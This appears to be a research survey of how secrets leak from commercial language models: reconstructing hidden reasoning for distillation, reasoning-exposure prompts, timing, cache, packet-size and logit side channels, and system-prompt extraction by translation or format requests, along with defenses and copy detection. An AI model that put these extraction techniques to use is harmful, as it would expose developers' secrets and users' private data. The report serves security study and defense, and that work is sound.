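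In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) compared training on a model's answers alone with training on both its answers and its reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on replies to 10,000 questions from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning anyone can read. Before this training, Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. Training on R1's answers alone lowered the score to 21.6%, while training on both the answers and the reasoning raised it to 43.7%.

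### Reconstructing the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well a copier could do if R1's reasoning were hidden. Their method, *trace inversion*, trains a model to expand short replies into long reasoning:

1. The copier puts 10,000 questions to a *surrogate*, a model whose reasoning it can read.
2. Another model condenses each piece of reasoning into a summary like those the target model provides.
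3. The copier trains an *inversion model* to do the reverse, so that it writes out full reasoning when given a question, an answer and a summary.
4. The copier puts 10,000 different questions to the target, has the inversion model expand the replies, and trains the student on the results.

For a realistic test, the surrogate was much weaker than R1, with only 1.5 billion parameters. The students included Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as well as Qwen, and the Llama student was tested on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

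| Training material | Qwen on JEEBench | Llama on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 42.1% |
| R1's answers | 21.6% | 44.0% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from answers | 29.7% | 44.8% |
| Reasoning reconstructed from answers and summaries | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| R1's real reasoning | 43.7% | 59.6% |

With summaries, reconstructed reasoning improved each student about half as much as the real reasoning did. Without summaries, it improved Qwen about a tenth as much and Llama about a seventh as much. Results for other combinations were less consistent. Qwen already scored 71.2% on MATH500, and R1's real reasoning added only one point. On a programming test, the real reasoning made Llama worse.

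The researchers also attacked a closed commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen scored 71.2% on MATH500 before any training, 68.4% after training on the model's answers, and 76.0% after training on reconstructed reasoning. The reconstructed reasoning therefore raised Qwen's original score by 4.8 points, and comparing it only with the answer-trained score overstates the benefit. The surrogate for this result was R1 itself. Training Qwen directly on R1's freely available reasoning gave 72.2% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench, where the reconstructed reasoning gave the same score. R1 is about as good at these problems as GPT-5.4 mini, so a copier who already had R1's reasoning gained little from the closed model.

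With the weaker surrogate, Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 19.7% after training on the surrogate's own reasoning. But 31.6% was only about three points above Qwen's score before training. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to be most useful when the target is much stronger than any surrogate the copier has. This seems plausible, but their tests on GPT-5.4 mini support it only modestly.

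Summaries made poor training material by themselves. Training Qwen directly on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers lowered its MATH500 score to 19.8%. But the summaries did help the inversion model. Without them, the attack that used R1 as the surrogate reached 71.8% instead of 76.0%.

The 10,000 requests to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28. The MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 requests to 80.8% with 15,000, so a copier with a larger budget could probably do better.

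Reconstructed reasoning can be useful without matching the original. When the inversion model had been trained on R1's reasoning, its reconstructions sometimes taught student models better than R1's original reasoning did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the dead ends in R1's reasoning, which the inversion model tends to leave out because it already has the answer.

### Prompting a model to reveal its reasoning

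A copier can also try to make the target write out its reasoning in the visible answer. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* with a method called reasoning exposure prompting. The prompt contains a few worked examples, each with a question, reasoning and an answer, formatted to look like code or program output. The model tends to follow the same pattern when it answers the real question.

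The text it produces could be its actual reasoning or a plausible explanation made up for the reader. To find out which, Lu and colleagues used open-weight models, whose hidden reasoning they could record. They compared texts using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

For Qwen3-14B, the visible reasoning scored 0.618 against the hidden reasoning the model wrote in response to the same prompt, but only 0.322 against the reasoning it wrote when asked the question normally. The visible reasoning therefore fairly closely followed the hidden reasoning from the same response, but the prompt may also have changed how the model reasoned.

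The lower score is less surprising given that a model's reasoning varies anyway. When the researchers asked the model to repeat its reasoning, without giving it examples, its hidden reasoning scored only 0.397 against its normal reasoning. ROUGE-L also compares wording, so two texts that use the same method in different words can score low.

Susceptibility varied widely among the models. Under the same prompt, Gemma-4-31B's visible reasoning scored 0.618 against its hidden reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b's scored 0.255 and the largest Qwen3 model's scored 0.188.

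Lu and colleagues report that, averaged over their tests, the exposed reasoning was 96.7% as useful for training a student as the real reasoning. But the gap between the two varied widely by test. On the mathematics problems in JEEBench, a student trained on Qwen3-14B's real reasoning scored 48.5%, while one trained on its exposed reasoning, filtered for correct answers, scored 35.2%. On the 2025 AIME competition, both scored 13.3%, or about four problems out of 30.

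Lu and colleagues did not test closed models because the providers' terms restrict this kind of extraction. Their results show that hiding reasoning doesn't reliably keep a model from repeating it. They don't show how well the method would work on Claude, GPT or Gemini, which also have filters and refusal training. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes a newer variant, EchoCoT, in which the attacker gives the model a "scratchpad" tool and gets it to save its reasoning there.

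### The price of decoded reasoning

Before the providers' fixes, the replay flaw gave copiers something very close to the real reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues estimated what it would cost to decode 10,000 pieces of reasoning with Claude Haiku 4.5. They allowed 12,000 tokens for each encrypted trace that Haiku read and another 12,000 for the copy it wrote, which makes 120 million tokens in each direction. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the cost is

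$$120 \times \$1 + 120 \times \$5 = \$720$$

which matches their estimate.

This estimate covers only the decoding. The copier would also have to pay for the stronger model's reasoning, unless the encrypted blocks came from public logs. The estimate also assumes that each decoding works the first time, which was more realistic for Haiku than for GPT-5.6 Luna. However, many traces would be shorter than 12,000 tokens, which would lower the cost. The researchers spent about $30,000 on API credits for the whole project, including the scan of public logs. Even if decoding cost ten times their estimate, the expense would not deter a company that trains large models.

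### Anthropic's allegations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions |
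| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This resembles trace inversion, except that the teacher model does the reconstruction. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers to guide reinforcement learning. Hiding Claude's reasoning would not prevent this, because the grades are the useful part.

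Moonshot allegedly first collected general replies, then tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These figures and attributions are Anthropic's own claims. The company says it identified the three labs with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. It says other companies had in some cases seen the same activity on their platforms. It also says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The announcement includes neither the underlying records nor any reply from the accused companies, so outsiders can't check the identifications.

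Anthropic's logs are probably better evidence of the volume of requests than of who sent them and why. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Telling the two kinds of traffic apart requires judgment, and Anthropic doesn't give an error rate.

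It also doesn't measure how much the replies improved anyone's model, but it states that these labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It uses this claim to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported. Its commercial and political interests are a reason to want independent evidence, though they don't make the allegations false.

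OpenAI made a similar accusation in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It alleged that DeepSeek had built automated ways to access OpenAI's models and routed requests through third parties to avoid detection, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*. Lu and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's threat intelligence group, which together describe extraction attempts that include pressing models to reveal their reasoning. These claims, too, come from the companies that say they were targeted.

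The July 2026 campaign that OpenAI linked to Moonshot involved about a thousandth as many requests as Anthropic alleged in February. But it specifically targeted reasoning, so comparing request counts is a poor way to judge how much the copiers gained.

### Checking accounts and altering text

Anthropic's February announcement describes stricter checks on educational, research and startup accounts, which copiers had often exploited, and classifiers that look for patterns of copying across many accounts. A single request usually looks harmless. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning, as an ordinary customer might. Such a request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

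The announcement doesn't say how much copying these measures prevented. Account checks make copying harder, but a reseller can replace a banned account. Anthropic later claimed to have sharply reduced suspected reasoning extraction, but that claim doesn't cover copying from ordinary answers.

Other defenses make the text itself worse for training. *Antidistillation sampling* makes the teacher favor tokens that researchers expect to harm a student. Libon and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Few paying customers would accept that loss in the teacher's accuracy, so a provider would probably have to use a milder, less effective version.

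Copiers can also clean up the text they collect. Libon and colleagues noticed that the altered text often repeated itself. Deleting the repeated passages before training significantly raised the student's accuracy, without further requests or any knowledge of how the defense worked. They argue that judging such a defense requires knowing how many requests the attacker can make, how many different questions it has and which API features it can use.

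*DistillGuard* (2026) compares several defenses but tests them only against a naive attacker. It describes its results as upper bounds on protection, since a better attacker could check the answers and discard bad ones, or train the student model to produce its own reasoning. Altering the reasoning does not protect against trace inversion, which uses only answers and summaries.

Libon and colleagues describe two other measures that became public when the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked. Anthropic's API could secretly add fake tool definitions to the instructions for some sessions, and it summarized what the model wrote between tool calls. The leak did not show how well either measure worked.

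Evaluations can also mislead if they stop too early. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, Javaheri and colleagues point out that developers increasingly combine distillation with reinforcement learning. Studies conflict on which of the two improves reasoning more when used alone, so it is unclear what makes stolen reasoning valuable.

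The order of training matters because reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reward, and a student that never solves a certain kind of problem provides none. Panfilov and colleagues, citing Javaheri and colleagues, say that distilled reasoning can lead a student to correct solutions it was previously unlikely to find. Suppose a defense limits a student to one correct solution in every 100 attempts. A test immediately after distillation might suggest that the defense worked, but that one success could be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

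### Detecting a copy

If a provider can't prevent copying, it may still be able to detect it in the finished model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspected copy with an earlier version of the same model. They give both models text $y$ written by a possible teacher and calculate

$$f = \ell_{\text{earlier}}(y) - \ell_{\text{suspect}}(y)$$

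where $\ell$ is a model's average loss per token on that text. A high $f$ means that the newer model finds the teacher's text much more predictable than the older one did. The researchers repeat this for several possible teachers, and the one with the highest score is the most likely source.

The method identified DeepSeek-R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven real models known to have learned from it. In an experiment with a very small student, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher.

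It is harder to determine whether a model had any of the candidate teachers at all. When the researchers calibrated their test on six of the seven models and applied it to the seventh, they detected six of the seven, and they raised no false alarms after removing R1 from the candidates. But a threshold taken from their laboratory models gave the right result in only 15 of 28 cases. When they tested for a teacher they had left out of the calibration, they wrongly accused another model in five of 19 cases. A provider that used the method to accuse a rival would need to calibrate it very carefully.

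The test also depends on the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven models. A provider could run the test with its own hidden reasoning, but an independent auditor would not have access to that reasoning, which makes accusations of copying harder for outsiders to verify. The auditor would also need token probabilities from the suspected copy, which are easy to get from an open-weight model but often unavailable from a closed one.

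When the researchers applied the method to models of unknown origin, it identified DeepSeek's R1 as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B and ranked OpenAI's o1 near the top of the candidate teachers for R1. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of copying. The researchers describe these results as preliminary because a real model may have had several teachers that were also trained on one another's outputs.

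Providers can also mark their text in advance. A *watermark* makes a model's word choices follow a faint pattern set by a secret key, and a student trained on enough of this text may inherit the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for this, but notes that a negative result rules out copying only on the subject tested. In its most practical setting, *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) detected 55% of copies with no false alarms in 100 trials, compared with 24% for an older method. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a watermark would survive trace inversion.

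### Kimi K3 and Claude

Panfilov and colleagues used closed models' reasoning, decoded through the replay flaw, to look for signs of copying. They focused on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

Kimi K3 was given the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning about a problem and wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. In one example, the text it was given was just "This is a known". Each answer was scored by how many words and short phrases it shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer. Kimi K3 generated up to 100 answers for each of 30 problems, and the closest match for each problem was kept.

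| Model | Science and mathematics, without opening | With opening | Other subjects, without opening | With opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.160 | 0.305 | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.239 | 0.241 |

Opus's opening made Kimi K3's answers more like Opus's on 29 of the 30 problems, but had no significant effect on Inkling, the comparison model. The start of Inkling's reasoning didn't significantly shift Kimi K3 toward Inkling's style, so Kimi K3 wasn't simply imitating any text it received.

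Without the borrowed opening, however, Kimi K3's answers were less similar to Opus's than Inkling's were. If Kimi K3 learned from Claude, the similarity shows up on this measure only when something prompts it, not in Kimi K3's normal answers.

Other tests supported the same conclusion. Decoded text from Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol was much more predictable to Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM-5.2, than to Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 also reasoned more like Opus when given a short opening from Opus, and one from Sol had a similar effect on Kimi K3.

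Panfilov and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive but inconclusive". They had few problems to work with, mostly from benchmarks. The decoded reasoning might contain errors, and they could not control how outside services ran the models. They did the analysis after the providers had fixed the flaw, so they could not decode more reasoning.

There are also innocent explanations. Claude's writing is widely available online, including in published agent logs, so a developer could train on it without sending Anthropic any requests. Kimi K3 could also have been trained on the output of another model that had learned from Claude. The comparison is consistent with Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot but can't confirm it. Moonshot could help settle the question by disclosing where Kimi K3's training data came from.

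### How much secrecy slows copying

Hiding a model's reasoning defeats the simplest form of distillation, which is training a student model on another model's outputs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training on answers alone improved student models little and sometimes made them worse. Copiers can get around this by reconstructing the reasoning, but that takes extra work and usually recovers only part of the benefit.

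How much they recover depends largely on what else they have. A copier with a weak surrogate recovered about half the benefit of R1's reasoning when it had summaries, and far less when it had only answers. A copier with a strong open model can learn from that model's reasoning directly, so hiding the reasoning of a comparable closed model hardly slows it. Hiding reasoning should therefore protect a provider most when its model is far ahead of every open one, and less as open models catch up.

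Summaries seem to matter more to copying than their length suggests. A provider that wanted to slow copying further could withhold them too, but its honest customers would then lose the only account of the reasoning they get. Withholding both the full reasoning and the summaries still wouldn't stop a copier from using the model to grade another model's work, or from collecting the code and tool calls that make up most of what Anthropic says MiniMax sought.

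These estimates come from student models with seven or eight billion parameters, mostly tested on mathematics. No published experiment measures how much hidden reasoning adds to the time or money a company needs to build a frontier model. The alleged campaigns suggest that such companies find it worth sending millions of requests for a closed model's visible output, even without its raw reasoning, though for now that evidence comes from the providers.

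## What length, timing and token probabilities reveal

A provider that hides a text may still give away facts about it, such as how long it is or how long the model took to write it. Security researchers call such measurable by-products *side channels*. They can let a user learn what a developer told a model to keep secret, a stranger learn what someone else has been asking, and a competitor measure properties of the model.

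### A secret read from the length of reasoning

Matthew Green's May 2026 Cryptography Engineering post on his replay tests also described a test of reasoning length. He put a secret in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. Then, acting as a malicious user, he asked the model to do a simple calculation if one bit of the secret was 0 and a very long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, so the model obeyed its instructions, but it reasoned for much longer when the bit was 1.

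The difference appeared in the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens and the time before the reply arrived. An attacker who has learned what short and long runs look like can classify each reply and recover the bit.

In the published test, the secret was one byte, and Green asked about each of its eight bits ten times, making 80 trials. He reports that he could extract application secrets this way, but he shows the results in charts and gives no error rate. At ten requests per bit, a 16-character password would take 1,280 requests, which a program could easily send.

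Better encryption would not hide the length of the reasoning, because the model does the extra work before the provider encrypts anything. The provider could pad every block to the same size, but the token count would still reveal the length. For this reason, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for verifying the output of commercial APIs, treats the length of hidden reasoning as public.

Rounding the token count wouldn't help much either. If the provider rounded to the nearest 1,000 tokens, the attacker could ask for a calculation that takes 5,000. Coarser rounding would make bills hard to check, and it would mostly affect developers, who already know what is in their application's instructions. End users who don't know the instructions could still time the reply. To hide the time, the provider would have to make every reply as slow as the slowest one.

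Green suggests that models could check a request against a policy before reasoning about it, but notes that the check often requires reasoning too. A simpler option for developers is to keep passwords out of the instructions.

The wording of ordinary answers can also reveal a secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers told eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to protect a number, then recovered it from the models' answers to harmless prompts about other things. They also extracted full social security numbers from an agent built to resemble a commercial one. Their comparison of the eight models shows the attacker's best case, since it uses the type of prompt and number of requests that leaked most from each model. A provider could not stop this attack by making every reply equally long and equally slow.

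### Fast replies from a shared cache

A model has to process a prompt before it can answer, and many providers temporarily store the results of that processing in a *prompt cache*. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the provider reuses the stored results and the reply starts sooner. If all customers share one cache, a customer can infer from a fast reply that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

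Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account, playing the victim, sent the same prompt of 5,000 random letters from one to 25 times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measured the time to the first token of the reply. The researchers collected 250 of these measurements and compared them with 250 for prompts that nobody had sent before. They set the threshold for detecting caching so that a provider that didn't cache prompts would appear to do so in fewer than one in 100 million tests.

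The researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, though only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI and Anthropic shared the caches for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku only within a customer's organization, as their documentation said. The researchers' average precision in recognizing cached prompts was mostly around 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

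An attacker has to know or guess the text to learn anything. For example, a rival with a copy of a confidential contract could check whether someone had recently submitted it to a model. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time, but failed. They couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token, and one wrong guess breaks the match. Each guess also enters the cache, so a repeated measurement may detect only the attacker's own earlier request. The researchers think an attack might be easier on a standard form where only a few personal details vary, but they didn't demonstrate one.

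The timings also showed that OpenAI's embedding model reused computation across prompts that began alike but ended differently. A model can do this only if it processes each token without using later ones, so Gu and colleagues were able to infer the model's basic design, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

After the researchers reported their findings in October 2024, at least five providers made changes, including ending cache sharing between organizations. Separate caches barely slow honest users down, because different organizations rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. A provider could instead delay replies that use the cache. This would still save computing power, but customers would no longer get faster replies.

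A delay would also be pointless if the provider reported how many tokens came from a shared cache, as many APIs do. DeepSeek's replies included a count of cached tokens, although Gu and colleagues detected no difference in timing. The count did no harm because DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user. Separate caches therefore let customers keep both the speed and the billing detail. However, users of one application often share its developer's account, so the developer may have to arrange separate caches for them.

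### Packet sizes in streamed replies

An eavesdropper on the network doesn't need an account with the provider. Chat apps usually *stream* a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model writes it. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides what each packet contains but not its size:

$$\text{size of encrypted packet} = \text{size of text} + \text{constant}$$

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network, an internet provider or a government can record these sizes and the gaps between packets. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this information is enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognize the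 money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic, and tested them on 20 versions left out of training.

The researchers scored each classifier on what share of the target conversations it caught and what share of its alarms were correct, with 100% as a perfect score. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The paper puts this threshold at 98%, but its results table doesn't support that. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%.

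McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could catch 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

The test was too small to establish this. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had produced a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 3,900, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms, and the observer would have a one-in-five chance of catching the one real case. The observer could therefore face about 13 false alarms for every correct one. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), acknowledges that the amount and variety of the data limit these projections. However, a real observer could collect more training data or watch the same person over many conversations.

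The researchers tried three remedies on GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly because it responded poorly to them:

| Remedy | Score before | Score after | Cost to users or provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger replies |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger jumps |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

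Sending tokens in groups of five or more worked much better for most of the other models they tested.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. In August, OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation" containing random text of varying length, and xAI also fixed the problem. Mistral added a similar field called "p" in September, and Microsoft protected its Azure models in October. Other providers declined to act or had not replied by November.

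Microsoft concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk on Azure. The 92.9% score came from an experiment in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering, and alarms are less reliable when the target topic is rare. The researchers projected five other results, with scores between 89% and 94% for models without the added text, to traffic with one target conversation in 10,000. If the observer tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations, at most 2.3% of the alarms would be correct. Microsoft's conclusion therefore seems reasonable for large-scale surveillance, though the company was judging its own product.

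Users can also protect themselves by choosing a service that doesn't stream, but they then have to wait for the whole answer before reading.

### Measuring a model from its scores

A model's token probabilities come from scores, or *logits*, which its last layer calculates:

$$z = Wh$$

Here $h$ is the *hidden vector*, a list of numbers the model computes from the text so far, and $W$ is a matrix of weights with one row for each token. The length of $h$ is the model's *width*, which providers often keep secret because it is a clue to the model's total size.

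Suppose a tiny model has four tokens in its vocabulary and a width of 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts produce the hidden vectors $(1, 2)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 5)$. Multiplying each by $W$ gives the scores

$$z_1 = (1, 2, 3, 0), \quad z_2 = (3, 1, 4, 5), \quad z_3 = (0, 5, 5, -5)$$

Someone who sees only the scores can work out that $z_3 = 3z_1 - z_2$. Each list has four numbers, but every list of scores from this model is a combination of $z_1$ and $z_2$. Those two lists are independent, so the width is 2.

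Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The APIs did not return every token's score, but they gave the probabilities of the top few tokens and let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens with a *logit bias*. The researchers raised a few tokens at a time into the top five, read their probabilities and corrected for the known increase. They repeated this until they had every token's score relative to that of one reference token.

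With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues found that its ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered each model's last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation, for $16 in total. They measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, and OpenAI confirmed the number but asked them not to publish it. They saw no immediate practical consequences and knew of no way to extend the attack to other layers, so it would not have given a competitor a working copy of a model.

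OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defenses. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but developers use it to control a model's choice of words. Allowing logit bias and probabilities only in separate requests would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the scores was another option, but it could make the model less useful.

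Providers have increasingly stopped returning token probabilities, according to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026). But Finlayson and colleagues showed on a small open model that the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, is enough to reveal the model's width and approximate its last layer.

This finding weakens another defense that Carlini and colleagues had proposed, replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. An attacker could forbid the model's first choice, then its second, and so on to recover the whole ranking. That takes one request per position, or about 50,000 for the small model.

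Rounding can reveal a model's actual token scores. Earlier attacks could recover only the differences between scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, give an example with two tokens whose scores are either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. The attacker uses logit bias to add 2 to the first token's score and very slightly more than 4 to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would narrowly win in both cases, but a computer stores numbers less precisely from 32 upward than just below it. In the first case, the sums reach 32 and the tiny excess is rounded away, so the scores tie and the first token may win. In the second case, the sums stay below 32 and the second token wins. The attacker can tell the two cases apart by seeing which token the model chooses.

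Chen and Gong could recover such a pair of scores exactly in at most 52 requests. They tested the attack on open models with common serving software, but not on commercial APIs. The attack works only if the model's scores stay the same between requests. They also found that subtracting the highest score from all the scores before adding the bias prevents the leak with unusually little overhead. In their tests, this didn't change the model's choices, so developers could keep using logit bias.

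Token probabilities can also expose hidden prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs a prompt from the probabilities over several steps of the answer. Providers could block that attack by removing the logit bias option, as some have done.

But when a provider withholds probabilities, honest users lose some ways of testing models. Rawat and colleagues' test for copied models needs probabilities. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that they also carry a pattern that identifies the model and is very hard to fake without its weights. An auditor who knew the pattern could check that customers paying for a provider's best model were getting it.

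Finlayson and colleagues propose returning only the order of the top tokens, without their probabilities. For the small model they tested, with a width of 512, somewhere between 370 and 16,000 tokens would be enough to identify the model but too few to recover its last layer accurately. They suggest a cautious limit equal to the model's width, so a provider that adopted it would disclose that width, the number OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish.

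## Leaks of system prompts, conversations and internal files

Some leaks took much less ingenuity than many of those described so far, which used methods such as replaying encrypted blocks or timing replies. Users have extracted system prompts from models by phrasing their requests well, a software bug showed ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' chats, and Anthropic left thousands of unpublished files where anyone could download them.

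### How a model comes to repeat its system prompt

A model reads the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Labels show where each part came from, but nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the parts differently. It has to learn in training that the developer's instructions outrank the user's. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites earlier research in which models often gave both sets of instructions the same priority.

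This training works best against requests that openly ask for the secret. Suppose a travel app's system prompt contains a staff discount code and an instruction never to reveal it. A direct request for the code plainly conflicts with that instruction. But if a user asks the model to translate its system prompt into French and leave any codes unchanged, the request looks like ordinary translation, and a model that follows it accurately will copy out the code.

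In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested this difference. They wrote 80 system prompts containing confidential details and kept the 46 that all seven of their test models protected against direct questions. They then asked each model to print its instructions in a particular format, such as TOML, a format for settings files. These requests often had success rates above 90%. Disguising the text with simple ciphers worked less well.

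The seven models were old or small, and included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another model judged the replies and counted partial or paraphrased disclosures as leaks. The results therefore don't measure how often a current model would recite its whole prompt, but they do show that a model's refusal to answer a direct question is little evidence that its prompt is safe.

### Extraction tests on recent models

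Serpa and colleagues ran a stricter test on far more models. The test covered all 363 text models in the October 6, 2026 catalog of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction not to reveal it in any form, including translations and games. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to get the code. An attempt counted as successful only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

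The agent got the code from 296 models, 86% of those it could question. Another 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for the test. The agent got the code from 116 models by asking for the instructions in French, and from 67 more by asking for a simpler English version with the code unchanged. It tried French first and stopped questioning each model once it had the code, so these numbers don't show that French works better than other languages. The attack needed little human skill. During one stretch of about five and a half hours, the agent worked alone and got the code from 59 models.

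Fifty models never revealed the code, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7. The models that did reveal it included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5. Towards the end, the researcher ran roughly 2,700 more conversations, mostly with models that hadn't yet revealed the code, and obtained only one more code. The newest flagship models therefore seem much harder to trick with these methods. The improvement hasn't been steady, though, since GPT-5 didn't reveal the code but the later GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did.

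Serpa and colleagues caution that a model that resists every technique they tried may still fail against another. They also stopped testing a model after one success, so the results don't show how often each model leaks. The code was a meaningless random string, so the study doesn't show whether a model would guard a customer's card number more carefully.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a 100% success rate on 41 models, but they used a loose definition of success. They didn't know most of the real prompts, so they counted an extraction as successful if a model described its instructions consistently across several attempts. In 68% of cases, the description contained little beyond the model's identity and generic advice about being helpful and harmless, and only Grok output the actual wording.

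Some of these models may have had no system prompt to reveal, because the researchers used an API, where Matthew Green found none for GPT-5 or Claude. A model that makes up the same prompt every time would pass a consistency test. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, an error that is unlikely to come from a genuine prompt.

The same researchers tested four frontier models with prompts they had written themselves. They scored how closely each extracted text matched the real prompt in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.719 without any protection and 0.676 when the prompt included an instruction not to reveal it. For Claude Opus 4.5, that instruction made the extraction slightly more accurate. A prompt that described known attack methods lowered the average further, but only to 0.587.

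### Designing for a prompt that leaks

A developer can also put a filter in front of the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a filter that examines a whole session because an attacker may spread an extraction over several messages that look harmless individually. It links messages with similar meanings and looks for repeated requests for the same thing, phrased in many ways.

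In tests with longer conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack but also flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of harmless traffic. At the higher rate, an app with a million harmless requests a day would block about 34,000 of them. Nayan and colleagues excluded attackers who split their questions among several accounts, as the people who tried to extract OpenAI's reasoning in July 2026 reportedly did.

OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, says in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. They should keep passwords and keys out of it and enforce important rules in ordinary software.

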